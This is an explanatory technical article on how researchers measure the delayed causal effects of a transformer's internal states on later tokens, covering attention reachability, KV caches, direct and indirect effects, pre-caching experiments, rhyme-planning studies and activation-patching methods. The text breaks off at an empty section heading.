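# Measuring the delayed effects of a transformer's internal states on later tokens

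## How an early internal state can affect a later token

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a stack of internal states, which are vectors of numbers, and uses them to predict the next token. It can also use these vectors in its computation at later tokens, even hundreds or thousands of positions further on. A state may therefore have almost no effect on the next token but a considerable effect on a token in the following paragraph. A state's effect on such later tokens is called its delayed effect.

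Researchers measure delayed effects by changing a state and rerunning the model, by taking gradients (the rates at which an output changes with the state), or by tracing the routes that an influence can take. Long before transformers existed, neuroscientists and economists worked on the related problem of telling from recordings whether one signal influences another after a delay. They had to guess how their signals were connected, but a transformer's connections are known exactly, so researchers can rule out many influences before measuring anything.

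### The grid of layers and positions

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid, with token positions as columns from left to right and layers as rows from bottom to top. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each column starts at the bottom with the token's embedding, a learned vector that depends only on that token. The model converts the vector at the top of the column into probabilities for the next token, so the top of column 5 gives the prediction for token 6.

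Within a column, information travels up the residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, where what one layer adds stays unless another layer removes it. Each layer has an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on each position separately, and attention, which connects the columns.

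An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the incoming state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the keys at position i and every earlier position, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the head's contribution at position i as a sum over positions j ≤ i. Each term is the attention weight a(i, j) times the state at j, multiplied by a single matrix that combines the value and output steps.

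The condition j ≤ i is causal masking: no position reads ahead.

Queries and keys determine where a head moves information from, and values determine what it moves. So an early state can affect a later one by supplying content or by changing where a later head attends. Elhage and colleagues found an example of the second effect in small two-layer models. A head in the first layer copies the identity of each token into the state of the token after it. A head in the second layer, which they call an induction head, uses that copy as part of its keys. When the same token appears again, the induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises the probability that it will come next. The induction head doesn't use the copied information until the token reappears, which can be much later in the text.

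### The KV cache

Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so later text cannot change a key or value that the model has already computed. During generation, the model therefore stores keys and values in the KV cache and computes states at only one new position per token. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes the cache as holding one key and one value for every layer and every past position, both computed from the state that the layer below produced at that position.

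When the model starts processing a new token, its only inputs are that token and the cache. Any influence an early state has on the new column through the network's internals must therefore pass through cached keys and values. The last layer's output never enters the cache, because no layer above it turns it into keys and values.

### The reachability rule

Attention is the only operation that mixes information across positions, and *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) bases its account of information flow on this fact. Attention in any layer takes as input the states that the layer below produced, so what a layer writes at one position can affect a later position only in a higher layer. On the grid, influence moves only straight up, or up and to the right.

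In a model with L layers, a state written by layer ℓ has L−ℓ attention steps left above it. When attention covers the whole text, one step can cross a single position or a hundred thousand, so a long delay needs no more layers than a short one. But each relay adds a step. A route through one relay position, which reads the source and is then read by the target, takes two attention steps, and a route through two relays takes three. A state from the second-to-last layer has one step left, so it can reach any later position directly but not through a relay.

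The last layer's output feeds into no further layers, so what it can affect depends on how the text is produced. In forced text, the researcher fixes every token in advance, and one position can influence later ones only through internal states. Changing the last layer's output at position i therefore changes the prediction for token i+1 but leaves the states and predictions at all later positions unchanged. The output may still correlate strongly with later states, since they all depend on the same earlier text.

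In free generation, the model samples its own tokens, and each sampled token becomes the input to the bottom layer at the next position. An early state can therefore also affect later tokens through the text itself. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) points out that this is the only way information from higher layers can reach lower layers in a standard transformer, and that little information gets through. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while the state it came from may have 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama 3.

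The rule limits what models can do. Tirosh and colleagues cite experiments by Biran and colleagues (2024) on questions that chain two facts. A model sometimes works out the first fact in such a late layer that too few layers remain to work out the second. Feeding the state from that late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of these failures.

Some newer designs deliberately let a position's final output influence later positions by a route other than the chosen token. The model that Tirosh and colleagues built passes each new position a vector derived from the previous position's output probabilities, along with the token. They tested a two-layer version on a task that requires tracking a sequence of permutations. The feedback model solved sequences of 12 steps, while an ordinary transformer of the same depth solved only up to 6, even with eight times the training. However,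 the feedback model had learned from the states of a transformer that fails at 12 steps. In such a model, the last layer's output can affect later predictions even when the tokens are fixed, so the architecture needs to be checked before assuming that the last layer's delayed effect is zero.

### Reach under windowed attention

Many models restrict some or all of their layers to a sliding window of the W most recent positions, which saves memory. Here distance does cost depth. A window of W positions spans W−1 steps from its newest position to its oldest, so one layer can carry information at most W−1 positions forward. DeLise and Cromelin derive the total by adding up the layers. Before any attention the state at a position depends only on its own token, a reach of 0, and each layer adds W−1. After L layers the reach is

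L(W−1).

With 3 layers and an attention window of 4 tokens, the final layer's state can depend on tokens up to 9 positions back. With 32 layers and a window of 4,096, it can depend on tokens up to 131,040 positions back. In a model with L layers and a window of W tokens, a state written by layer ℓ can affect final-layer states up to (L−ℓ)(W−1) positions later, so states from high layers have a much shorter reach. A layer with full attention removes this limit for states written by earlier layers. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for instance, follows every three windowed layers with one full-attention layer.

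The formula gives the maximum distance over which a state can influence later tokens, but not how much influence reaches that far. *LT2* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers several times, proves this maximum by induction and then models how the influence weakens. It assumes that attention spreads evenly over the window, and that at each layer a position keeps 95% of its own state and takes 5% from attention. Under those assumptions, the useful range is about 1.5 windows, regardless of depth. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* likewise puts the effective range on the order of W at any depth.

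The claim that the horizon does not depend on depth looks too strong. The LT2 bound applies a penalty for each hop between windows but does not count the ways to distribute the hops over the layers. Two hops can be placed in a 32-layer stack in 496 ways. In the same 95/5 model, about 48% of the weight in the final state of a 32-layer stack has gone through attention at least twice, compared with roughly 1% in a 4-layer stack. The horizon should therefore lengthen as layers are added, though it will stay well short of L(W−1). Trained heads also do not spread their attention evenly, and DeLise and Cromelin found usable information from beyond the window in some pretrained models.

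### What counts as an effect

"Causal" has two meanings in this field. In "causal masking", it means only that no position can attend to later positions. A causal effect is the difference that an intervention on the computation makes. To measure it, researchers set a state to another value, recompute everything downstream, and compare the result with the run in which the state kept its value.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give the formal version. They treat the network's computation graph as a causal graph. The intervention do(Z = z′) replaces the function that normally computes the state Z with the constant z′. The total effect of changing Z from z to z′ on an outcome Y, for a given input text, is

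Y under do(Z = z′) minus Y under do(Z = z).

To measure how an early state affects a later outcome, researchers replace the state's value and record how much the outcome changes. The outcome might be the score of a particular token or one coordinate of a later state. The result applies to that text and that pair of original and replacement values. The same state can show no effect with one replacement and a large effect with another, so a reported effect means little unless the replacement is also reported. A common replacement is the value that the same state takes on a different input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this substitution an interchange intervention and uses it to define total, direct and indirect effects.

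The source is the state that the researcher changes, and the target is the later state or output where the researcher measures the effect. The lag is the number of positions between them, so a source in column 10 and a target in column 60 have a lag of 50. At lag 0, the source and target are in the same column, and the effect is on the next token. A source's lag profile is a plot of the size of its effect against lag. If a state matters only later, its profile starts near zero and rises at longer lags.

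The total effect of a source state on a later target token includes every route between them. The direct effect is the part that reaches the target in one attention step, without passing through another position. To isolate it, a researcher changes the source state while keeping the states at the positions in between at their original values.

McGrath and colleagues define a direct effect more narrowly. They hold every other component fixed, including the attention heads at the target's own position. An earlier position can then never have a direct effect on a later output, because its influence has to pass through at least one head. Their direct effects and position-level direct effects are different quantities and should not appear in the same table.

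Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, retells the case of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill may therefore raise the risk directly while lowering it indirectly, and its total effect can be positive or negative. In a transformer, too, strong direct and indirect effects can cancel, leaving a total effect near zero.

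In a linear system, the direct effect is the same whatever values the intermediate variables are held at. Transformers are not linear, so the direct effect can depend on those values, and the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. Treatment leads to recovery, so the total effect is 1. Treatment without aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is 0. Pearl's indirect effect, measured by giving the aspirin without the treatment, is also 0.

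*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) defines the indirect effect by keeping the treatment and returning the intermediate variable to its baseline. Under this definition, the entire effect is indirect. Both answers are valid, but they assign the interaction between the direct and indirect routes differently. The same choice arises whenever a later position uses information it reads from the source only if a relay position has also passed something on.

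Delayed effects are, in one respect, much easier to measure in transformers than in patients. Pearl notes that measuring such effects in people would require testing the same person twice, with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. A transformer can process the same forced text any number of times with a single state altered. McGrath and colleagues add that the researcher also knows the full causal graph, including every parameter. However, the variables in that graph have no obvious meaning.

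### An example with three positions and two layers

This example uses a simplified transformer with three positions and two layers, where the state at each position in each layer is a single number instead of a vector. It has no MLPs, and its attention weights are fixed. A head passes on the number it reads, multiplied by the attention weight. In layer 1, position 2 reads position 1 with weight 0.4. In layer 2, position 3 reads position 1 with weight 0.1 and position 2 with weight 0.5. All other attention weights, including those from a position to itself, are zero.

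Now raise the number at the bottom of column 1 by 1. The table gives the resulting change in every cell.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The residual stream carries the extra 1 through the layers at position 1. In layer 1, position 2 receives 0.4 of it. In layer 2, position 3 receives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from position 1 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from position 2, so the total effect is 0.3. Holding position 2 at its original value reduces this to 0.1, which is the direct effect. The other 0.2 is relayed through position 2. The direct and relayed effects add up exactly to the total because the example is linear.

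The attention weight from position 3 to position 1 is 0.1, so using it to measure influence would miss two thirds of the effect. The missing part is the product of two attention weights, 0.5 × 0.4. Elhage and colleagues show that two heads in sequence behave like one virtual head whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. In a long text, this product sums the contributions from every possible relay position, and many small contributions can add up to more than the direct one.

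The effect also depends on the layer of the source. The input at position 1 has an effect of 0.4 at lag 1 and 0.3 at lag 2. If the source is instead the state of position 1 after layer 1, the effect is 0 at lag 1 and 0.1 at lag 2. Position 2 has already read from position 1 by then, so the source cannot act through the relay, and only a small delayed effect remains. If the source is the state after layer 2, the effect is zero at every lag, as the reachability rule requires.

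Real attention heads transform what they read before passing it on. Ferrando and colleagues warn that attention weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply, and a large weight on a tiny vector has little effect. Real weights also change under intervention, because changing a state changes its keys. Even if the weights are frozen, they don't determine the total effect. Suppose two separate heads read positions 1 and 2 in layer 2, and the head reading position 2 multiplies what it reads by −0.5. The relayed part becomes 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.4 = −0.1, which cancels the direct 0.1. The total effect of position 1 on position 3 is then zero, although no attention weight has changed.

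## Evidence that models store information for later positions

A transformer's internal states contain some information about text that the model has not yet produced. Researchers detect it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained, in this case, to predict a token several positions ahead from a state. It isn't obvious why the information is there, because the training loss measures how well each position predicts the next token.

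Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for why a model's internal states contain information that is useful at later positions. In pre-caching, the model computes features at one position for use at later ones, even though they don't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs account, the model computes only features that help predict the next token, and these happen to be useful later too.

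Both explanations imply delayed effects, but only a breadcrumb should also have a clear effect at lag 0.

Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because the losses at later positions also shape earlier states. A transformer applies the same weights at every position. Write θᵢ for the weights as position i uses them, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The training gradient is then the sum, over all pairs with i ≤ j, of

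∇θᵢ ℓⱼ.

The terms with i = j improve each position's own prediction. The terms with i < j encourage pre-caching, because they change what the model computes at position i to lower the loss at position j.

### Training without gradients from later positions

Wu and colleagues trained models without the i < j gradient terms, which they call myopic training. Later positions still read earlier states, but their losses no longer affect how the model learns to compute those states. If the myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must matter for the task.

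The first experiment uses a task designed to reward pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a random bit that equals 1 with probability p. When the bit is 0, the correct output is xₙ. When it is 1, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing sin(10xₙ) at position n does not help with the output there, but it means later positions don't have to compute ten sines at once.

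Two-layer transformers with ordinary training reached losses between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p. The myopic models' losses were between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26. Linear probes also found sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary models' states after the first layer. The probes could not have derived it from the input, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) are almost uncorrelated. At p = 0.01, the model still computed these sines, although later positions never use about 90% of them.

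Ordinary text gave a much smaller gap. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 64-token passages, in four versions.

| Version | What it reads from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Its own states | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Its own states, which later losses did not shape | 3.40 |
| Fresh model attached to the ordinary one | The ordinary model's frozen states | 3.26 |
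| No access | Nothing | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, using states it computed only to predict the next token. This supports the breadcrumbs account for small models.

Comparing the fresh model with the ordinary one tests whether ordinary training gives up next-token accuracy to store information for later positions. The fresh model reads the ordinary model's stored states, but later positions don't use its own states, so its training can optimize for the next token alone. It improved on the ordinary model by only 0.02, so ordinary training gives up little next-token accuracy.

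Pre-caching became more important in larger models. In Pythia, a family of open models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training widened steadily from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Training the larger models from scratch would have needed more data, so Wu and colleagues continued training ordinary pretrained models, either with the later gradients or without them (the myopic versions). The pretrained models could already have learned pre-caching, and the myopic versions may have kept some of it. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiments could not detect preparation over longer distances.

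The evidence for pre-caching was clearer in arithmetic. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros add no information but give the model more positions at which to compute. Longer padding helped the ordinary model but cut the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. Predicting the next padding zero requires no multiplication, so myopic training does not reward computing the product at those positions.

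### Splitting the training gradient into three parts

A feature can also turn up where it is useless for a third reason. The model uses the same weights everywhere, so a feature that helps at one position may appear at others as a by-product. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. They split the training gradient for a state at a given layer and position into three parts:

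- The direct part runs from the loss on the next token back through that state.
- The pre-cached part runs from the losses at later positions back through that state.
- The shared part does not pass through the state at all, but changes the weights that compute it.

Rofin and colleagues separate the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient by computing it twice, once normally and once with the state blocked so that no gradient passes through it. The gradient computed with the block is the shared part. The difference between the two gradients is the direct part for the loss on the next token, and the pre-cached part for the losses on later tokens. The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient.

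Rofin and colleagues also apply the split to a single feature, which requires training the model twice. After the first run, they use a linear probe to find the direction in the finished model's states that represents the feature. The second run uses the same random seed and the same data in the same order. At every step of this run, they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its value in the finished model, and they add up these contributions over the run.

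They applied this to a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Such models are known to represent the state of the board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For those squares, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from −4.69 to 2.74. The pre-cached contribution was positive (0.55 to 3.05), and so was the shared one (2.93 to 9.91). So the model learned to represent these squares partly because they would matter later, but circuit sharing appears to have contributed more. Wu and colleagues' two explanations do not include circuit sharing. The result comes from a single trained model.

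Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer language models on 64-token excerpts from simple children's stories. Models trained without gradients from later positions reached a loss of 3.29 ± 0.02, compared with 2.53 ± 0.10 for models trained normally. This gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2, although these models are far smaller.

The two gaps are probably not comparable. Wu and colleagues block the gradient before the matrices that produce keys and values, so later losses can still train those matrices. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after the matrices, which then learn only from each position's attention to itself and are not trained to produce keys and values that later positions can use. Some of the 0.76 gap may therefore come from poorly trained attention rather than missing pre-caching. The story models also trained for only 1,000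 steps.

The story models did not need pre-caching to represent simple syntax. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, and the direct contribution to these features was much larger than the pre-cached contribution. The exception among the features tested was a token's position in the original story, which began to develop through the pre-cached part of the gradient in the ordinary models.

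Retraining a large model to repeat this analysis would take a lot of compute, so for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues instead measured the effects of features in the trained model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They set one feature to zero at the token where it was most active and recorded how much the model's predictions changed over a short stretch of following text. The ratio Q summarizes a lag profile in one number by dividing the total change at later positions by the change in the immediate next-token prediction. Features related to code and formal structure were more likely to have very high or very low values of Q.

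Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead than usual from Gemma's states. Features with a high Q contributed less to this map than features with a low Q. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result shows that predicting later tokens from a state is different from influencing them. But a linear map can only use information that already resembles the later token. A pre-cached intermediate result, like the sines in the synthetic task, may need more processing before it helps predict that token, in which case the map would miss it.

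### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Training experiments explain why a model might store information for later. To find out whether a particular piece of stored information affects later text, researchers have to change it. In the best-known case, a study of rhyming, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

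Lindsey and colleagues broke down the model's states with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces the outputs of the MLP layers using sparse features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features on that token, the model tended to end the line with "habit". The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

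They also suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green" at one prompt position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline, according to *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026). In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

This is a delayed effect with a lag of several tokens. It is also compatible with the breadcrumbs account, because a plan can be useful for the next token too. A plan to end on "rabbit", for example, helps the model choose "like" a few words earlier.

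The position test used a single poem, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They did not report how strongly they changed the features. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on the same model because Anthropic has not released the weights.

### Tests on open models

Several groups have since looked for rhyme planning in models with public weights. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found evidence of it in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the states at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the state of a single token at the end of the first line switched the second line to the new rhyme. In most models, this worked about as often as the model rhymed correctly without intervention.

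Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words before the rhyme make it more likely. They removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. A shared topic could explain part of this. If the first line ends in "night", for instance, the second is more likely to mention light, whether or not the model is planning a rhyme.

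These results do not establish which state holds the rhyme. Maar and colleagues used whichever token worked best, the newline or the last word of the first line. Changing the last word's state could affect the rhyme even without a plan, because the model may attend to that word only when it needs a rhyme.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the two positions separately with activation patching. They replaced one token's states at all layers with states from a run on a first line with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line then took on the other rhyme.

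| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma 3 27B made substantial use of the newline. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the newline in many of the others, and generally did so better in larger models, but replacing that information made almost no difference. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of a delayed effect.

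In Gemma 3 27B, the newline passes information about the rhyme from the last word to later positions. Replacing the last word's state changes the rhyme in the early layers but largely stops doing so around layer 30, where replacing the newline's state starts to change it. By that point, the newline's state already contains the rhyme information. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Their patching tests used only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other models is large. Model size alone doesn't explain the contrast, since Llama 3 70B shows no such transfer.

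Jacopin's tests on four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters were also negative. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a rhyme-word feature at the newline made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme at the end to match. However, Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, so the tests could have missed a plan stored in other kinds of features.

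A second experiment avoided this problem by replacing the newline's whole state at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The replacement came from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the preceding line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could easily produce. The test could have detected an effect of 1.4%, so it rules out an effect close to the 70% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least for this model and this position.

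Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found mixed results in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When they weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme, the 8B and 14B models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Ma and Rui saw almost no effect from patching the newline in models of the same sizes, but the two studies may have changed different tokens. Hanna and Ameisen also raised the new rhyme's features to seven times their usual strength, whereas patching inserts values that the model itself produced.

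In a follow-up test, Hanna and Ameisen restored the original words and kept the intervention in place, to rule out that it worked by changing the generated words. The new rhyme appeared about as often as with the altered words, so the effect did not depend on them. This also means that the models had done little to prepare the line for its new ending.

Features traced in the larger models suggest that these models instead retrieve the rhyme near the end of the second line, when features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line. The earlier state has a delayed effect, but the model does most of the computation when it needs the rhyme.

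The same study found clearer planning over a very short distance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model needs to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Of the models whose features were analysed, only the 14B model did this reliably. Removing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. This kind of planning directly improves the next-token prediction, so the model could learn it without any gradient from later positions.

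### Retrieval after the source has left the cache

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether models store information at later positions by deleting the keys and values from the positions where it first appeared. They ran five models with a rolling KV cache that kept only the 512 most recent positions. After each new token, the oldest keys and values were discarded and the rest were not recomputed. Each prompt gave a secret code, continued with filler text and ended by asking for the code. The researchers compared the model's scores for four possible answers, so chance accuracy was 25%.

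The experiment varied how far the code lay before the final 512 tokens. At a distance of 1, the last token of the prompt can still attend to the code's cached state, and all five models scored 100%. When the models instead recomputed the final 512 tokens from scratch, they averaged 24.4%, which is chance level. At a distance of 2 or more, the code's own state is no longer available when the model answers.

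The table gives the accuracy with the rolling cache, over 100 trials per figure. The long version introduced the code with a longer phrase.

| Model | Short version, distance 2 | Long version, distance 2 | Long version, distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
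| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

With 100 trials, the smallest Qwen model's scores are too close to 25% to rule out guessing. Mistral and Glimmer, the two strongest models, are both designed with sliding-window attention. Training with limited windows may have taught them to pass information along, but the models also differ in size, data and architecture.

Successful retrieval must involve a relay, in which the states of other positions hold the code because they attended to it, or to another position that had, while it was still in the cache. The text is forced, so the model cannot have repeated the code in its output. The code's keys and values are no longer in the cache, and the recomputed runs confirm that the remaining tokens do not reveal it.

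At short distances, this relay may span only a few tokens. At a distance of 2, the second-to-last token of the prompt can still attend directly to the code. The model has processed the question by then, so it may find the answer there and pass it on one position without having stored the code in advance.

In another experiment, DeLise and Cromelin put more text between the code and the question. They announced in the prompt that a secret would follow a certain marker, then gave the marker and code later, after some filler. They placed the code 32 to 256 positions before the final window, so its state had left the cache before the question began. When the filler between the announcement and the code was shorter than 512 tokens, Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. With 512 tokens or more, they averaged 62.9% and 39.9%, while the other three models stayed close to chance.

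In these trials, states at filler positions must have carried the code, even though the code is little help in predicting more filler. That looks more like pre-caching or circuit sharing than breadcrumbs, but only a training experiment could show how the models learned to do it.

The accuracy figures do not show which states carried the code. In a 32-layer model, a cache of 512 positions holds keys and values at 16,384 combinations of layer and position. The score could be the same whether one filler token held the whole code or hundreds each held a trace of it. A wrong answer does not show where the code is either, since the code may still be present in a form that the model cannot use for this question. DeLise and Cromelin note that finding the states that carried the code would require intervening on the retained states.

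## Changing an early state and measuring what follows

Researchers test whether a state carries a secret code or a planned rhyme by replacing the state and rerunning the model. A forward pass (one run of the model over a text) computes all later positions, so one rerun gives the effect at every lag. The procedure has six steps.

1. Run the model on a text and store every state and prediction. This is the clean run.
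2. Choose the source: a layer, a position, and the part of the state to change, such as the whole residual stream or the output of one head.
3. Choose the replacement value.
4. Run the model again on the same tokens. Insert the replacement at the source and compute everything that depends on it as usual.
5. Compare each later prediction with the clean run and record the change against the lag.
6. Repeat with other texts and source positions, and combine the changes at each lag into a lag profile.

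If the model chose its own tokens in step 4, the two runs could soon contain different texts, and their positions would no longer correspond.

A position may have mattered even if replacing its state at one layer has no effect. Replacing its residual stream after layer 20, for example, changes what later positions read in layers 21 and above, but in layers 1 to 20 they still read the original keys and values. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the last word's state above about layer 30 hardly changed the rhyme, because the newline position had already read that word's state in earlier layers.

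Averaging in step 6 can also hide an effect. An induction head uses stored information only when a token reappears, which happens at a different lag in each text, so a large effect in each text becomes a small average effect at many lags. Taking the maximum avoids this, but a single unusual token can then determine the result.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) measured the angle by which typos in prompts to Llama 3.1 8B turned the model's states 1 to 30 tokens later. The angle fell below 15% of its value at the typo within about 10 tokens, then declined slowly. Results were similar for Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. However, the angle is measured the same way in every direction, so a small turn could still determine a later word.

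### Choosing the replacement

Researchers commonly use four kinds of replacement.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero in every coordinate | The model may never produce such a state |
| Mean | The state's average over many texts | An average of many states may resemble none of them |
| Resampled | The state from a randomly chosen text | The result depends on the draw |
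| Counterfactual | The state from a matched text that differs in one respect | Someone has to write the matched text |

The first three are often described as removing the state's information, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that they can remove too little or too much. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true, and paired each statement with a false or true counterpart. Suppose a neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its counterpart, with midpoint m. Replacing a with v then gives a dose of

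λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the opposite statement.

For example, take a = 3 and a′ = 1, so m = 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes it well past its value on the opposite statement. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 2.5, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5 and leaves half the signal in place. The two ablations therefore measure different things, even on the same neuron. Counterfactual replacement always gives a dose of −1.

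For a lag profile, the matched text must also have the same length and the same tokens after the source. Otherwise, differences at later positions could come from the later tokens themselves.

### Restoring a state or damaging it

Activation patching can be used to restore a model's answer or to damage it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the restoring version with three runs. The clean run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one state with the corresponding state from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that state was enough to restore the answer. The damaging version puts a state from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the model needs the original state.

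The damaging and restoring versions of the experiment can give different results. If either of two states is enough for the answer, damaging one changes nothing, but restoring one when both are damaged recovers the answer. If both are necessary, damaging either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one doesn't recover it.

Restoring one position may also fail because later positions still attend to corrupted states elsewhere. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) makes this precise by splitting the difference between two runs into two terms. The first comes from changing the chosen state while the rest of the context stays fixed, and it is the only term that patching the state recovers. The second comes from changing the rest of the context.

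In an example from *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), Qwen2.5 0.5B reads two versions of a movie review that differ in two words and has to say whether the movie is great or terrible. Patching either word's state at layer 2 moves the answer about half as far as patching all positions in that layer. Patching a whole layer always reproduces the other version's answer exactly, because everything above it depends only on those states. Researchers can use this to check their code.

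### Measuring the change

Zhang and Nanda compare three metrics. The first is the probability of the correct token. The second is the logit difference, which subtracts the score of an alternative token from the score of the correct one, before the model converts scores into probabilities. With LD for this difference, the share of the clean result that a patch restores is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

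A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The third metric is the KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens, P in the clean run and Q in the changed run:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. If corruption has already pushed the probability close to zero, a harmful component can't lower it much further.

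Most positions in an ordinary text have no obvious pair of tokens to compare, so KL divergence is more practical for a full lag profile. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a source helped or hurt. For small changes, it also grows with the square of the change in the scores. If the change in the scores falls to a tenth, the KL divergence falls to about a hundredth, which makes the lag profile look much steeper. Taking the square root corrects this.

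Testing every source in a text of n tokens with an L-layer model takes one clean run plus nL changed runs. For 1,000 tokens and 32 layers, that is 32,001 forward passes for each kind of replacement. Counterfactual replacement adds one run on the matched text. Reusing the clean states reduces the work, since each changed run only has to recompute states in layers above the source, from its position onwards, which is about a quarter of all states on average. Testing every pair of sources would still take about 512 million runs. Gradient methods can approximate the effects of all single sources in a few passes.

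### Skipping a layer at earlier tokens only

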